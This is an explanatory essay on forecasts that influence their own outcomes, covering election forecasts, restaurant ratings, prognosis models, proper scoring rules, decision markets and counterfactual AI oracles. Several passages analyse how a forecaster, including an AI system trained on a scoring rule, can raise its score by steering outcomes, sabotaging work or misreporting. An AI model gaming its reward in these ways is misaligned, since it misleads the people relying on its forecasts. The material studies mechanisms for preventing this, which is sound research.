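Respondents who saw a candidate's probability of winning expected a landslide. Some had confused the probability with the vote share, and 8.6% of those who saw only a probability gave a vote share within one point of it. But about 93% of respondents said they would vote, whichever forecast they saw.

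The researchers then made voting costly in a game with 1,171 people recruited online. Each player started with $15 and played five rounds on a randomly assigned team. Voting cost $1 and supposedly raised the team's chance of winning. Players gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it didn't. Before deciding whether to vote, they saw their team's projected vote share and probability of winning, which the researchers had set at random.

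Players voted less often as the probability moved away from 50%. The estimated slope was −0.17, so a forecast of 70% lowered voting by about 3 percentage points compared with a forecast of 50%, and a forecast of 90% lowered it by about 7. The researchers detected no effect from the vote share, but that estimate (a slope of −0.13) was imprecise, so they may have missed one.

Gelman (2020) reviewed the dispute that followed in *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout*. The forecaster Nate Silver said that the experiment contradicted its own hypothesis because people who saw probabilities were underconfident. Gelman couldn't find the basis for this claim, but there is one in the table. People who saw an 87% chance of winning estimated the chance at only 69.9%. The same people overestimated the candidate's share of the vote by almost 10 points. Whether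 they were too confident depends on which of these beliefs affects their decision to vote, and the survey can't show that.

Oleg Urminsky, who had run similar studies with Lucy Shen, made a more damaging objection. He and Shen also found that probabilities lead to more extreme beliefs than margins do, but when they combined four of their studies (854 people), they found no significant effect on intentions to vote. He added that the two kinds of forecast lead to similar beliefs when a race is close, and that when it isn't, a great many voters would have to stay at home to change the result. *Projecting Confidence* had put a price on voting because, one of its authors replied, a survey can't detect an effect when nearly everyone claims they will vote. Gelman thought the null result on voting was too noisy to be informative. He was also generally sceptical of large effects from small interventions,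 and said he didn't know whether forecasts could swing an election.

That verdict seems fair, because a player who saves a dollar by not voting has little else to consider, while real voters also have habits, and friends and campaigns that urge them to vote. Evidence from real elections is less clear. Westwood and colleagues cite a study of French overseas territories, where turnout was 12 percentage points lower when people voted after the release of exit polls. Exit polls leave much less doubt about the result than a forecast published weeks earlier, so a forecast probably has a smaller effect.

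Lower turnout also doesn't change the winner if both candidates lose the same proportion of their supporters. The forecast can defeat itself only if a larger share of the leader's supporters stay home. Westwood and colleagues give some reasons to expect this. In their survey, probabilities increased people's certainty most when their own candidate was ahead, and in 2016 the audience for forecasting websites leaned Democratic. But in a reply to FiveThirtyEight's podcast that R-bloggers republished, they said they couldn't establish whether forecasts were decisive that year.

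One commenter on Gelman's post said that forecasters should allow for the effect of publishing their own forecasts. Another replied that there might then be several valid forecasts, as there are for the bank run. This seems unlikely if the only effect is that the leader's supporters stay at home, because the leader's chance then falls as the forecast rises, and a decreasing f has at most one fixed point. If publishing a 90% forecast cut the leader's chance to 86%, the accurate forecast would be a little above 86%. Nobody has measured the effect well enough to make this correction.

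Westwood and colleagues also describe an error that helps separate a forecast's influence from that of the news behind it. On the night of the 2018 congressional elections, FiveThirtyEight's live forecast handled partial vote counts incorrectly and briefly gave the Republicans a 60% chance of keeping the House of Representatives. The Republicans' odds on the betting site PredictIt rose above 50%, and yields on US government bonds rose by 2 to 4 hundredths of a percentage point. The same counts may have misled the traders, but financial experts said little else was happening at the time. The episode shows how a published forecast can affect other forecasts and asset prices, even when it can do little to change the votes.

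### Restaurant ratings

Ratings offer a cleaner test because websites round them. Yelp, which collects customers' reviews of businesses, displays a restaurant's average to the nearest half-star. A restaurant with an average of 3.74 shows 3.5 stars, while one with 3.76 shows 4, although their customers liked them almost equally. If the second restaurant fills up more often, the displayed rating is the likely reason. Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design.

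Anderson and Magruder (2012), in *Learning from the Crowd*, applied this design to 328 restaurants in the San Francisco Bay Area. An extra half-star made a restaurant sell out 19 percentage points more often, an increase of 49%. The effect was larger where diners had fewer other sources of information. *Reviews, Reputation, and Revenue* uses a similar design and finds that an extra star raises revenue by 5 to 9% at independent restaurants but has no effect at chains.

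A rating is only loosely a forecast. It summarises past meals, but people read it as a prediction of the next one. These studies show that people act on a published number even when only rounding separates it from the next lower one. They don't show that ratings make themselves true, because a full dining room doesn't make the food better. But people must act on a forecast for it to fulfil or defeat itself, and that step was hard to isolate in the election studies.

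Over a longer period, low ratings make restaurants more likely to close, as Anenberg, Kuang and Kung (2022) showed using a regression discontinuity in *Social learning and local consumption amenities*. A prediction that a poorly rated restaurant will close may therefore come true partly because of the rating. In their simulations, these closures raise average restaurant quality, but only by about a tenth of a star.

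### Accurate forecasts that lead to harm

Boeken and colleagues credit van Amsterdam and colleagues (2025) with the point that a correct forecast can be harmful if it leads to a bad action. In medicine, a prediction model can stay accurate while doctors who act on a poor prognosis make treatment decisions that harm patients. By contrast, diners may benefit when a poor rating closes a restaurant.

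Suppose that patients with a fast-growing tumour have a 40% chance of surviving two years with an aggressive treatment and a 20% chance without it. To spare patients a pointless ordeal, doctors give the treatment only if a model predicts at least a 30% chance of survival. If the model predicts 40%, doctors treat these patients and 40% survive. If it predicts 20%, perhaps because its developers used records from a hospital that rarely treated such tumours, the patients go untreated and 20% survive. Both predictions are fixed points, but the lower one leads to 20 more deaths per 100 patients within two years.

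A hospital that checked only the model's accuracy would find nothing wrong, and the model might even appear to improve. If patients with slow-growing tumours continue to receive the treatment and have a 70% chance of survival with it, the survival gap between the groups widens from 30 percentage points to 50, which makes the model look better at distinguishing them. Retraining it on the hospital's new records would only confirm the 20% survival estimate for the other group.

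The bank's depositors know they would prefer the 10% forecast, but the doctors may not realise that a 40% forecast would be equally accurate, because they no longer treat the patients whose survival would show it. Forecasting survival separately with and without treatment would reveal the difference treatment makes, but the hospital would have to get the 40% figure from a trial or from other hospitals that still treat these tumours.

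## What payment for accuracy rewards when the forecaster has influence

The doctors in that example made an accurate but harmful forecast by accident, whereas a forecaster who is paid for accuracy has a reason to make one deliberately.

Suppose the director pays the publishing manager by the Brier score for her forecast of whether the report will come out by 30 June. Once she has chosen a plan, an honest forecast still gives her the best expected score. But that score is −p(1 − p), where p is the chance of publication by that date, and she controls p through her choice of plan.

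| Plan | Chance of publication | Expected score if honest |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on as now | 0.40 | −0.24 |
| Hire an editor | 0.70 | −0.21 |
| Suspend all other work | 0.85 | −0.1275 |
| Withhold her own chapter | 0.05 | −0.0475 |

Events are easiest to predict when they are nearly certain to happen or nearly certain not to. The manager can't raise the chance above 0.85, but she can lower it to 0.05, so paying her only for accuracy favours sabotage followed by an honest forecast of 0.05.

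She also wants the report to appear, which may be enough to keep her from sabotaging it. If the director deducts k times the Brier score from her pay, hiring the editor is worth 50 − 0.21k to her and withholding the chapter is worth 5 − 0.0475k. Withholding is better for her only if k is above about 277. At that level, the difference in pay between a perfect forecast and the worst possible one is nearly three times what publication is worth to her. A small prize for accuracy is therefore fairly unlikely to lead someone who cares about the work to sabotage it.

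Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, were concerned that a prediction market on terrorist attacks might encourage terrorism, and that a company's internal market on a product release might encourage sabotage. They call a payment scheme "principal-aligned" if it gives participants no reason to take actions that the organiser doesn't want, and they work out which proper scoring rules have this property.

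If the director adds a bonus of 1 to the Brier score when the report comes out on time, the manager always gains by making that more likely. The bonus doesn't depend on the forecast, so honesty is still best, and the expected payment becomes p − p(1 − p) = p², which rises with p. The manager now expects 0.72 if she suspends her other work and almost nothing if she withholds her chapter. With a smaller bonus, she could still gain by lowering a chance that was already close to zero.

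Shi and colleagues also found that any principal-aligned scheme with n participants can, in the worst case, cost the organiser on the order of n times as much as an unprotected one. This is probably because everyone who could ruin the report needs a bonus for its success. In the unprotected market that Di and colleagues study, each trader is paid her own forecast's score minus the previous trader's, so the payments add up to the last score minus the first, however many people trade. An organiser may find it cheaper to ban people with influence from trading.

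A market of this kind rewards the manager for moving the probability far from the market's estimate, rather than for making the outcome certain. If the market's estimate is r and she honestly corrects it to p, her expected gain under the Brier score is (p − r)². If the market's estimate is 60%, her expected gain is 0.01 from hiring the editor and 0.30 from withholding her chapter.

Di and colleagues reach a more reassuring conclusion about Alice and Bob, two coworkers who choose each week whether to work hard on a project and then trade on its success. If hard work itself leaves them better or worse off on balance, by an amount within a certain range, they work exactly as hard as they would without the market, and they trade honestly. They might slack off and misreport only if hard work leaves them neither better nor worse off. But the market doesn't improve their behaviour either, so they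 don't work hard if they find it not worth the effort. The proof also assumes that each of them expects the other to think no further ahead than the current round.

### Paying people to predict their own actions

Sometimes the client wants predictability itself. A company that runs shuttle buses to a big event can save money if passengers tell it in advance when they will travel and then keep to that time. *Predicting Own Action* (Oka, Todo and colleagues, 2014) studied how to pay people for such predictions.

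In their main example, a worker has to photograph a certain place tomorrow, either in the daytime or at night. She states a probability for each today, and tomorrow she looks at the weather and decides. Her own benefit from each choice, before any payment, is:

| | Sunny (70%) | Cloudy (20%) | Rainy (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daytime | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Night | 0 | 5 | 8 |

The client pays her by a strictly proper scoring rule, up to a maximum of 5. She does best by declaring a 90% chance of daytime, then working in the daytime if it is dry and at night if it rains. She would prefer the same schedule without the payment, so the client learns her plans and nobody loses.

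If the maximum payment is 10, she does better by forecasting with certainty that she will work in the daytime, and then going out even in the rain. On a rainy day she gives up a benefit of 8 to collect 10 from the client. This becomes the better choice when the maximum payment reaches about 8.5. Her forecast is accurate in both cases, but with the larger payment she makes it accurate by ignoring the weather.

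Oka and colleagues prove that strictly proper scoring rules are the only payments under which every worker's best declaration always matches what she will then want to do. They assume that she can find this declaration and knows the chances of each kind of weather. Some distortion of people's choices is therefore unavoidable, though the loss can't exceed the maximum payment. The worker also never gains by leaving her choice to a coin toss, because the payment favours declarations that put most of the probability on one action.

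In another simulation, workers met a situation they hadn't foreseen. Higher payments made them declare fewer actions as possible, but more likely to choose one of the declared actions when the surprise came. A bus company would probably be pleased with this, but a client who wanted the worker to respond sensibly to surprises would not.

### Announcing a certain bank run

In the bank-run example, the forecaster can influence the outcome only through her announcement. Suppose the newspaper pays her by the Brier score. Oesterheld and colleagues don't give her scores, but we can calculate them from their published response function:

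| Announced chance of a run | Actual chance after the announcement | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8.2% | −0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | −0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | −0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | −0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | −0.054 |

The honest forecasts of 10% and 90% earn the same score, so the score gives her no reason to prefer the one that makes a run unlikely. She scores highest by announcing that a run is certain. This makes a run 94.6% likely, and being 5.4 percentage points too high lowers her score only slightly. If she is unwilling to start a run, her best-scoring announcement is about 3%, which is also inaccurate.

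Misreporting slightly improves the forecaster's expected score because it adds very little error and reduces uncertainty about the outcome by much more. If she announces 91% rather than 90%, the chance of a run rises to 90.6%. The squared gap between her forecast and the actual chance grows from zero to about 0.00001, but the uncertainty term p(1 − p) shrinks by 0.005, several hundred times as much.

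With the Brier score, the best announcement p satisfies a simple equation unless it is 0% or 100%:

p − f(p) = s × (p − ½)

Here s is the slope of the response function at p, or how much the actual chance changes for a small change in the forecast. The left-hand side is her error, which is zero only if the forecast has no influence at that point or she announces exactly 50%.

For the flood forecaster, whose warnings lower the risk, s is −0.5. The accurate forecast was 40%, but she earns slightly more by announcing 42.5%, which lowers the chance to 38.75%. Her error of 3.75 points is s times −7.5 points, the difference between her forecast and 50%. Few residents would object to such a small exaggeration, and it may even do some good. The distortion can be much greater when a forecast is self-fulfilling. If s is 0.5 everywhere and the only accurate forecast is 60%, a forecaster maximizes her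 expected score by announcing 100%, which raises the chance to 80% and her expected score from −0.24 to −0.20.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that this isn't peculiar to the Brier score. For every strictly proper scoring rule, there is a response function with exactly one accurate forecast where some other forecast scores better. They then assume that the scoring rule is smooth and that the response function is random and smooth, with no particular value or slope having a positive probability. In that case, the best forecast is almost never accurate unless it lies at the edge of the range. The theorem doesn't apply to a rain forecast, because the slope is exactly zero. When a forecast has a very small influence, the theorem still applies, but the error will be very small too.

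### Better scoring rules for two outcomes

The size of the error depends on the scoring rule as well as the influence. Let G(p) be the expected score of an honest forecaster when the chance is p. Its slope G′ measures how much she gains by moving the chance, and its curvature G″ measures how much a small misreport costs her. For two outcomes, the bound that Oesterheld and colleagues derive amounts to

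error ≤ |s| × |G′| / G″

The bound increases with the forecaster's influence and decreases with the curvature of G. For the Brier score, G′ is 2p − 1 and G″ is 2, which gives the equation above.

A client can make G′/G″ as small as she likes by choosing a rule with G(p) = e^(Kp) and a large K, because the ratio is then 1/K everywhere. With K = 50 and an influence of at most 0.5, the error can't exceed one percentage point. So for a yes-or-no event, a client who knows a limit on the forecaster's influence can get forecasts as accurate as she wants.

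Hardly anyone would want to use such a rule, because with K = 50, a small misreport costs the forecaster about 4,000 times as much near two thirds as near one half. If mistakes near one half cost her a few cents, the client has to put large sums at stake elsewhere. An AI system trained with this rule might learn to be accurate near two thirds but not near one half. Oesterheld and colleagues show that every rule with this guarantee has the same defect, and that the defect grows exponentially as the client demands more accuracy.

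The rule doesn't make the forecaster neutral between accurate forecasts either. Because G rises with p, she prefers the highest one, so she would steer the bank towards a 90% chance of a run. A mirror-image rule would make her prefer 10%, but the client would have to decide in advance which outcome to favour.

This method fails when there are three or more possible outcomes, as when the newspaper forecasts a run, a government rescue or neither. No proper scoring rule can then guarantee arbitrarily accurate reports if the client knows only a limit on the forecaster's influence. When the influence is small, the unavoidable error grows at least in proportion to it.

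### How large the errors were in simulations

Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated forecasters who maximise their expected Brier score on yes-or-no events. They used straight-line response functions and varied the slope and the accurate forecast. For slopes up to 0.5, the largest error matched their theoretical bound of half the slope, so a slope of 0.2 allowed errors of up to 10 percentage points. At higher slopes the largest error fell, because the event's probability followed the forecast closely and the forecaster couldn't announce more than 100%.

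They then tried events with five possible outcomes and generated 1,000 random linear response functions. They gave up on 52 that took more than two minutes to solve. In the other 948, the average distance between the best forecast and the resulting probabilities was 0.10, and the median was 0.076. (The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared errors, so 0.10 could mean that one probability was 7 points too high and another 7 points too low.) The error was only modestly correlated with the strength of the influence (0.31) and depended more on the position of the accurate forecast.

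These figures don't measure how wrong real forecasters are. In the five-outcome simulation, the probabilities of the outcomes changed completely depending on which one was forecast as certain. Few real audiences respond so strongly to a forecast, and the researchers describe the setting as a toy.

### Forecasters who don't count on their influence

The newspaper that updated its forecast every month ended up at 10% or 90%, never at 100%, even though a forecast of 100% scores best. Updating every month and choosing the best-scoring forecast lead to different results because the two methods hold different things fixed.

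The forecaster finds the best-scoring, or "performatively optimal", forecast by comparing how each possible announcement would score after people had reacted to it. Under the monthly method, the forecaster instead takes last month's runs as given and chooses the forecast that would have fitted them best. The forecast stops changing when it is the best response to the outcomes it produces. Such a forecast is "performatively stable", and under a strictly proper scoring rule it must be a fixed point. At 90%, the newspaper has no reason to change its forecast if it takes the 90% rate of runs as given, and has one only if it realises that announcing 100% would cause more runs.

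Oesterheld and colleagues think AI systems trained in the second way could be safer, because their forecasts would be honest and they wouldn't choose among the honest forecasts to serve any goal. But which honest forecast a system reached would still depend on where it started, and some updates, like those for the steeper onion prices, never settle on one.

A client can't easily make a human expert ignore her own influence on the outcome, but the client can reduce each forecaster's influence by using many of them. In a model of a prediction market, Oesterheld and colleagues find that the price is close to a fixed point if each trader has only a small weight, because no trader can move the outcome enough to profit.

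### Paying only for the error

Boeken and colleagues suggest removing the reward for predictability from the payment. In the expected Brier penalty, (f − p)² + p(1 − p), only the first term measures the forecaster's error. The client can't observe p, but if she sees several outcomes under the same forecast, she can estimate the second term and subtract it.

Suppose a traffic service announces a 70% chance of a jam on each of 20 similar mornings, and there are jams on 12. The observed rate is 0.60, so the squared gap between forecast and outcome is 0.01. Some of this gap is due to chance, so the client subtracts an estimate of that part, 0.60 × 0.40 / 19 = 0.0126. The resulting penalty is −0.0026, a tiny bonus. The penalty from any single batch is unreliable, but its expected value is exactly (f − p)², where f is the forecast and p is the true probability of a jam.

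Under this payment, the newspaper's forecaster expects the same amount whether she reports 10%, 60% or 90%, and less for any other forecast. The manager would gain nothing by either sabotaging or improving her report. However, the client needs at least two cases with the same forecast and the same underlying chance, so the method can't be used on a report that comes out only once.

Competition can remove the same term without repeated cases. Suppose a client pays forecaster A her Brier score minus the score of a rival, B. A's expected payment is

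(f_B − p)² − (f_A − p)²

The term p(1 − p) has cancelled out, so making the event more predictable helps A and B equally and earns neither of them anything.

Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, uses competition of this kind for a client who asks what would happen under each available action and then chooses one. Giving a separate forecast for each action doesn't remove the temptation to manipulate. In an example from Boeken and colleagues, a forecaster who finds traffic on Route A hard to predict falsely forecasts a severe jam there, so that everyone takes Route B, where she can forecast well. Nobody then learns what Route A would have been like, which makes such forecasts hard to score. Hudson shows that when forecasters compete in a zero-sum contest, where one's gain is the other's loss, they no longer have an incentive to influence which action the client takes.

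The client has to find a second forecaster who knows about as much as the first. Two equally good forecasters expect to earn nothing from the contest, so she would have to pay them a fee to take part. Competition also doesn't restrain a forecaster who can act secretly. If the manager's rival expects her to hire an editor and forecasts 70%, the manager can secretly withhold her chapter, forecast 5%, and expect to win by 0.65², or about 0.42.

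None of these payments deals with an expert who cares about the client's decision for other reasons. For example, a drug company might forecast a severe flu season because it hopes the government will stockpile its medicine. *Predicting Own Action* mentions this case when it describes Boutilier's earlier paper, *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*. In that paper, the client adds a payment that offsets the expert's interest in each decision, so that the total behaves like a proper scoring rule. To set this payment, she needs to know how much each decision is worth to the expert. If she knows this only roughly, she can't guarantee an honest forecast, but she can calculate a limit on how far it will be from the truth.

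### Scoring forecasts that nobody reads

A client might pay only for forecasts that nobody reads, since those can't influence anyone. Armstrong and O'Rorke (2017), in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, proposed this for AI oracles, systems that only answer questions. In their design, a separate mechanism occasionally erases the oracle's answer before anyone sees it, and the oracle's reward depends on its accuracy only when that happens. The oracle has to answer before it knows whether its answer will be erased, so its best answer is always what would happen if nobody read it.

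*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains that the oracle has no reason to influence events in the world where people read its answer. Those events don't affect its reward, so it can't increase that reward with a self-fulfilling prophecy.

For the flood, this oracle would answer 60%. That is a useful warning but a poor forecast, because the risk drops to 30% once residents read it and prepare. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) similarly argues that people who ask about future risks want self-negating predictions.

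The drawback is that residents don't prepare when the warning is erased. If that happens one time in 20, the overall chance of a disastrous flood rises by 0.05 × (0.60 − 0.30), or 1.5 percentage points. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* describes a variant in which erasures occur only in the model that the system uses for planning. The city would then always receive its warning, but the forecast's accuracy would depend on how well the model represents an unwarned city.

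Armstrong and O'Rorke point out that the method also restricts the questions people can ask. If someone asks whether a medical treatment will work, doctors must still test the treatment when the answer is erased, or there will be no result to score the answer against. People must also avoid asking a second oracle the same question after an erasure. If the first oracle predicts that they will ask and act on the reply, it will forecast a world in which people have read an answer.

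A client could try the same thing with human forecasters and sealed envelopes, though it wouldn't stop the manager from withholding her chapter.

### Forecasting for a policymaker with a target

In these examples, the audience reacts to a forecast but doesn't try to work out why the forecaster made it. Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu (2024), in *Forecasting with Feedback*, study a forecaster who wants to minimize squared error and a policymaker who uses her forecast to steer the outcome towards a target.

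Suppose a central bank's economist knows privately that inflation will average 6% if the bank does nothing. The target is 2%. The bank takes her forecast at face value and changes inflation by x times the gap between the target and the forecast. She doesn't know how forceful the bank will be, and thinks x is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9. If she announces a figure g points above the target, her error is 4 − (1 + x)g, and its expected square is

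(4 − 1.5g)² + 0.16g²

plus a constant for shocks that nobody can foresee. The first term is the square of her average error. She could make it zero by announcing 4.67%. The second term is the uncertainty she creates by provoking a response of unknown strength, and it is smaller when her forecast is closer to the target. Her best forecast is therefore 4.49%, although she expects inflation of 4.76%. If she knew x, the second term would disappear and her best forecast would be unbiased.

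A cleverer bank knows that she shades her forecasts and corrects for it, which gives her a reason to shade them further. In the equilibrium that Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu consider most plausible, she announces 3.2%. The bank works out that inflation would have been 6% and responds to that, so inflation averages 4%. Her forecast is now 0.8 points too low on average, three times the error with the naive bank, and yet the bank has learned everything she knew. (If the variance of x is above a quarter, the model has no equilibrium of this kind.)

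Economists often treat persistent bias as a sign that forecasters are irrational or that they mind errors in one direction more than the other. Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu offer their model as another explanation for the bias in inflation forecasts by the US Federal Reserve's staff, which were too high for long periods and too low for others. From the mid-1980s to the early 1990s, inflation a year ahead rose roughly one for one with the forecast. By the mid-2000s the relationship had turned negative, and towards the end of the data in 2016 it had almost disappeared. This could happen if the Fed had become more determined to hit its target. A central bank that fully offset every expected deviation would keep inflation near the target on average, whatever its staff had forecast.

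The model fits these facts partly because it is so flexible. Small changes in the assumed strength of policy can turn a strongly positive relationship into a strongly negative one. Lieli and Nieto-Barthaburu don't claim it is the only explanation. It is also unclear how much the staff were trying to anticipate the Fed's decisions, because their forecasts usually started from an assumed path for interest rates. A forecast that assumes unchanged policy will be biased if the bank changes policy in response to it, which is a simpler explanation than the model's. Either way, a long run of errors in the same direction isn't enough to show that the staff were bad at forecasting.

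## Asking for a forecast of every option before choosing one

The director in the publishing example can ask anyone who knows the business to forecast the report's chances under each plan, instead of relying on the manager's table. He can pay them for accuracy and choose a plan after seeing their forecasts. A decision market does this through trading. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) describes its two parts: a set of conditional markets, one for each option, and a decision rule that turns their prices into a choice.

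Suppose he is choosing between hiring an editor and carrying on as now, and opens a market for each. A contract in the editor market pays £1 if the report comes out by 30 June and nothing if it doesn't. If he doesn't hire an editor, he cancels every trade in that market and refunds the traders. The carry-on market works the same way, with refunds if he does hire one. After a week, editor contracts cost 70p and carry-on contracts cost 40p. He reads these prices as chances of 70% and 40%, decides that the difference justifies the fee, hires an editor and refunds the carry-on traders. On 30 June, someone who bought an editor contract at 70p gains 30p or loses 70p. Someone who bought a carry-on contract at 40p, because she thought the report would come out on time without an editor, gets her 40p back and never finds out whether she was right.

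In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, the economist Robin Hanson traces the idea to his 1999 article "Decision Markets". He soon gave the name "futarchy" to the version in which governments use the prices. In his talk slides, *Conditional Markets*, Hanson builds the contracts without refunds. Traders swap contracts that pay $1 if the United States moves troops for contracts that pay $1 if it moves troops and war follows. If one war contract trades for 0.3 of a troop contract, traders put the chance of war at 30% if the troops move. If the troops stay, both contracts are worthless and nobody gains or loses from the swap.

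### Steering the choice towards the easier forecast

A forecaster who earns money only on the chosen option can profit by influencing the choice. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from Othman and Sandholm (2010) with one expert and two options. Option A succeeds with probability 0.5 and option B with probability 0.25. The client picks whichever option has the higher forecast and pays the expert the Brier score of that option's forecast.

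If she reports honestly, he picks A and she expects a Brier score of −0.25. If she reports 0.2 for A and the true 0.25 for B, he picks B and she expects about −0.19. The lie halves the client's chance of success, and he can't detect it from the results because B succeeds as often as she said it would. The logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability that the expert gave to what happened, has the same problem. Under it, she expects −0.69 if she is honest and −0.56 if she tells the same lie.

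Boeken and colleagues also give an example in which the forecaster does best by lying about both options. The client in this example uses a stranger decision rule, picking B only if the forecast for A is at most 0.4 and the forecast for B is at least 0.4.

| Client's rule | Report for A | Report for B | Choice | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the higher forecast | 0.50 | 0.25 | A | −0.25 |
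| Pick the higher forecast | 0.20 | 0.25 | B | −0.19 |
| Stranger rule | 0.50 | 0.25 | A | −0.25 |
| Stranger rule | 0.40 | 0.40 | B | −0.21 |

Under the stranger rule, she has to overstate B to get it chosen, and B is enough easier to forecast that the error is worthwhile for her. Boeken uses the −0.21 figure in lecture slides without stating the rule, which could suggest that ordinary clients face this problem. A client who picks the option with the higher forecast will at least get an honest forecast for that option.

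Othman and Sandholm prove that no symmetric scoring rule meets two requirements when the client picks the option with the highest forecast chance of success. Honesty must always be among the expert's best reports, and every best report must lead the client to the best option and give that option's chance of success correctly. A scoring rule is symmetric if the payment doesn't depend on which outcome we call "success".

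The reason is short. Let G(p) again be the expected score of an honest forecast when the chance is p. Symmetry means that G(p) = G(1 − p), and strict propriety means that G curves upwards, so G is lowest at p = ½. Therefore

G(0.25) > G(0.5)

for every such rule, and the expert prefers B. A rule can escape only by treating success and failure differently, and not every asymmetric rule does. Othman and Sandholm show that a well-known family due to Winkler also fails, but they construct a rule that works.

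Boeken and colleagues prove a broader result for clients who might use any decision rule. Write S̄(F, P) for the expected score from reporting F when the true distribution is P. Suppose there are two distributions, P₀ and P₁, and a false forecast F̃ of P₁, such that

S̄(P₀, P₀) < S̄(F̃, P₁) < S̄(P₁, P₁)

In words, the condition is that lying slightly about something easy to predict pays more than telling the truth about something hard to predict. When it holds, there is a decision rule under which the best-paying report is wrong even about the option the client chooses. The numbers in the example satisfy the condition, since −0.25 < −0.21 < −0.1875, and nearly every scoring rule in use satisfies it in some cases. A correct set of conditional forecasts exists in every case the theorem covers, so the problem comes entirely from how the forecaster is paid.

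Trading adds another temptation to misreport. Suppose option A has a true chance of 0.5 and the market prices it correctly, while option B is priced at 0.2 and one trader knows that its true chance is 0.4. The market pays her only for improving the forecast of the option the client chooses. If she corrects B to 0.4, the client picks A and she earns nothing. If she raises B to 0.51, the client picks B and her expected profit is 0.2² − 0.11² ≈ 0.028. Othman and Sandholm found that a trader in such a market can always benefit from exaggerating. A later trader could push B back down, but the first trader's profit would then depend on guessing what the others will do, which is not a question about the options.

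### Choosing at random

Chen, Kash and colleagues (2011), in *Decision Markets with Good Incentives*, make the untested forecasts matter by giving every option some chance of selection. The client might choose the better-looking option with probability 0.95 and the other with probability 0.05, then divide the forecaster's score by the probability of the option he took. With honest scores of −0.25 for A and −0.1875 for B, she expects

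0.95 × (−0.25 / 0.95) + 0.05 × (−0.1875 / 0.05) = −0.4375

The selection probabilities cancel, so she gains nothing by changing them. Reporting 0.2 for A now costs her 0.09 whichever option looks better.

Dividing the scores is essential. Boeken and colleagues tried the stranger decision rule without dividing the scores, and had the client choose by coin toss a third of the time. An honest report then earned −0.24, less than the −0.22 earned by falsely reporting 0.4 for both options.

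To keep the forecasts honest, the client must sometimes take an option that he believes is worse. He can do this rarely, but if he takes the worse option one time in a thousand, he has to multiply the score by a thousand when he does. Hudson points out that people often can't commit to taking a really bad option with any probability, however small, and may not know exactly what probabilities they are using. If a surgeon's computer selects an operation that everyone expects to kill the patient, the surgeon won't perform it, and forecasters who foresee this lose the incentive to be honest.

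*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) suggests paying forecasters to predict something the client can observe whichever option he chooses. A publisher choosing between two covers could show both to a panel of readers, pay for forecasts of the panel's ratings, and then print whichever cover he likes. He doesn't have to choose at random, but the forecasts are informative about sales only to the extent that the panel's ratings predict them. Many decisions also have no suitable proxy.

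### Paying a share of the result

Oesterheld and Conitzer proposed in 2020 that the client pay the expert in proportion to how well things turn out for him, so that she wants the same outcome he does. In the example with two options, if success is worth 1, any report that ranks A above B earns her an expected 0.5, and any other report earns her 0.25.

The weakness is that "any report" includes 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. The client makes the right choice but can't rely on either number. Boeken and colleagues repair half of this by adding a small accuracy payment:

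S(F, a, y) = U(a, y) + Δ × S′(F(Y | A = a), y)

U is the client's benefit from option a and outcome y, S′ is a strictly proper scoring rule, and Δ is smaller than the gap in expected benefit between any two options. In the example the gap is 0.25, so Δ could be 0.2. With the Brier score, the forecaster then expects to earn 0.5 − 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.45 by being honest, about 0.42 by inflating her forecast for A to 0.9, and about 0.21 by steering the client to B. The accuracy payment is too small to give her a reason to steer the client to B, but large enough to make her tell the truth about A. Her forecast for B can still be anything below her forecast for A, and no payment of this kind can change that if the client never tries B.

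The client has to know the smallest gap, which is a problem because he needs the expert to tell him how the options compare. Boeken and colleagues suggest that he might know it for high-risk, high-reward choices such as a bold marketing campaign. He also has to put a value on every outcome, which is easy enough for a company that cares about profit. Hudson, who is concerned with AI systems that advise people, thinks this is often very hard, and adds that the scheme can fail if an outcome changes what the client wants or his ability to report it honestly.

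### Removing the reward for easy forecasts

The estimated-error payment from the traffic example, which leaves out the part of the penalty due to chance, also works for several options if the client applies it separately to each option he has taken. The expert then has no reason to prefer B.

But she has no reason to prefer A either. If she reports 0.2 for A and 0.25 for B, the client picks B, her forecast of B is correct, and her expected penalty is zero, the same as if she had been honest. An expert with even a slight private interest in B would take advantage of this. The client can prevent this by sometimes choosing at random, because she is then penalized for an error about A whenever A is chosen. Unlike the method of Chen and colleagues, this doesn't require the client to know the probabilities with which he chose. He does need repeated cases, so he could use it for a hospital's choice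 between two routine treatments but not for a decision to go to war.

Hudson's zero-sum contest removes the same reward without needing repeated cases. When there are more than two forecasters, each receives her own score on the option the client took, minus the average of the others' scores on it. The forecasters here can influence events only through the client's choice. That still leaves the question of why they tell the truth about options he might not take.

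In Hudson's main theorem, the client judges each option by the most favourable forecast anyone gives it. Suppose two forecasters both understate A at 0.2, so the client picks B and their scores are equal. If one of them reported the true 0.5 for A instead, the client would pick A and she could expect to outscore the other by 0.3² = 0.09. Or suppose one forecaster overstates B at 0.8. Her rival can report the true 0.25 without changing the client's choice, since he uses the more favourable figure, and can expect to outscore her by 0.55², or about 0.30. Whenever a lie would mislead the client, some forecaster can gain by changing her report, so in equilibrium he gets the best option and a true forecast of it.

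When two forecasters disagree, a client who doesn't want to ignore the less favourable forecast can average the two, provided that his preferences satisfy a standard condition of expected-utility theory. With three or more, a single honest forecaster may be unable to offset the others' unduly low forecasts for an option. Hudson then requires either that the forecasters cooperate or that the client occasionally leave one of them out at random.

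Hudson also proves that zero-sum rules are the only symmetric scoring rules that can achieve this. But the proofs rely on the strong assumption that all the forecasters know the true probabilities. In one variant, the client gets the truth about every option by always choosing one on which the forecasts differ. As Hudson says, the slightest error in any forecast would then make him choose an arbitrary option.

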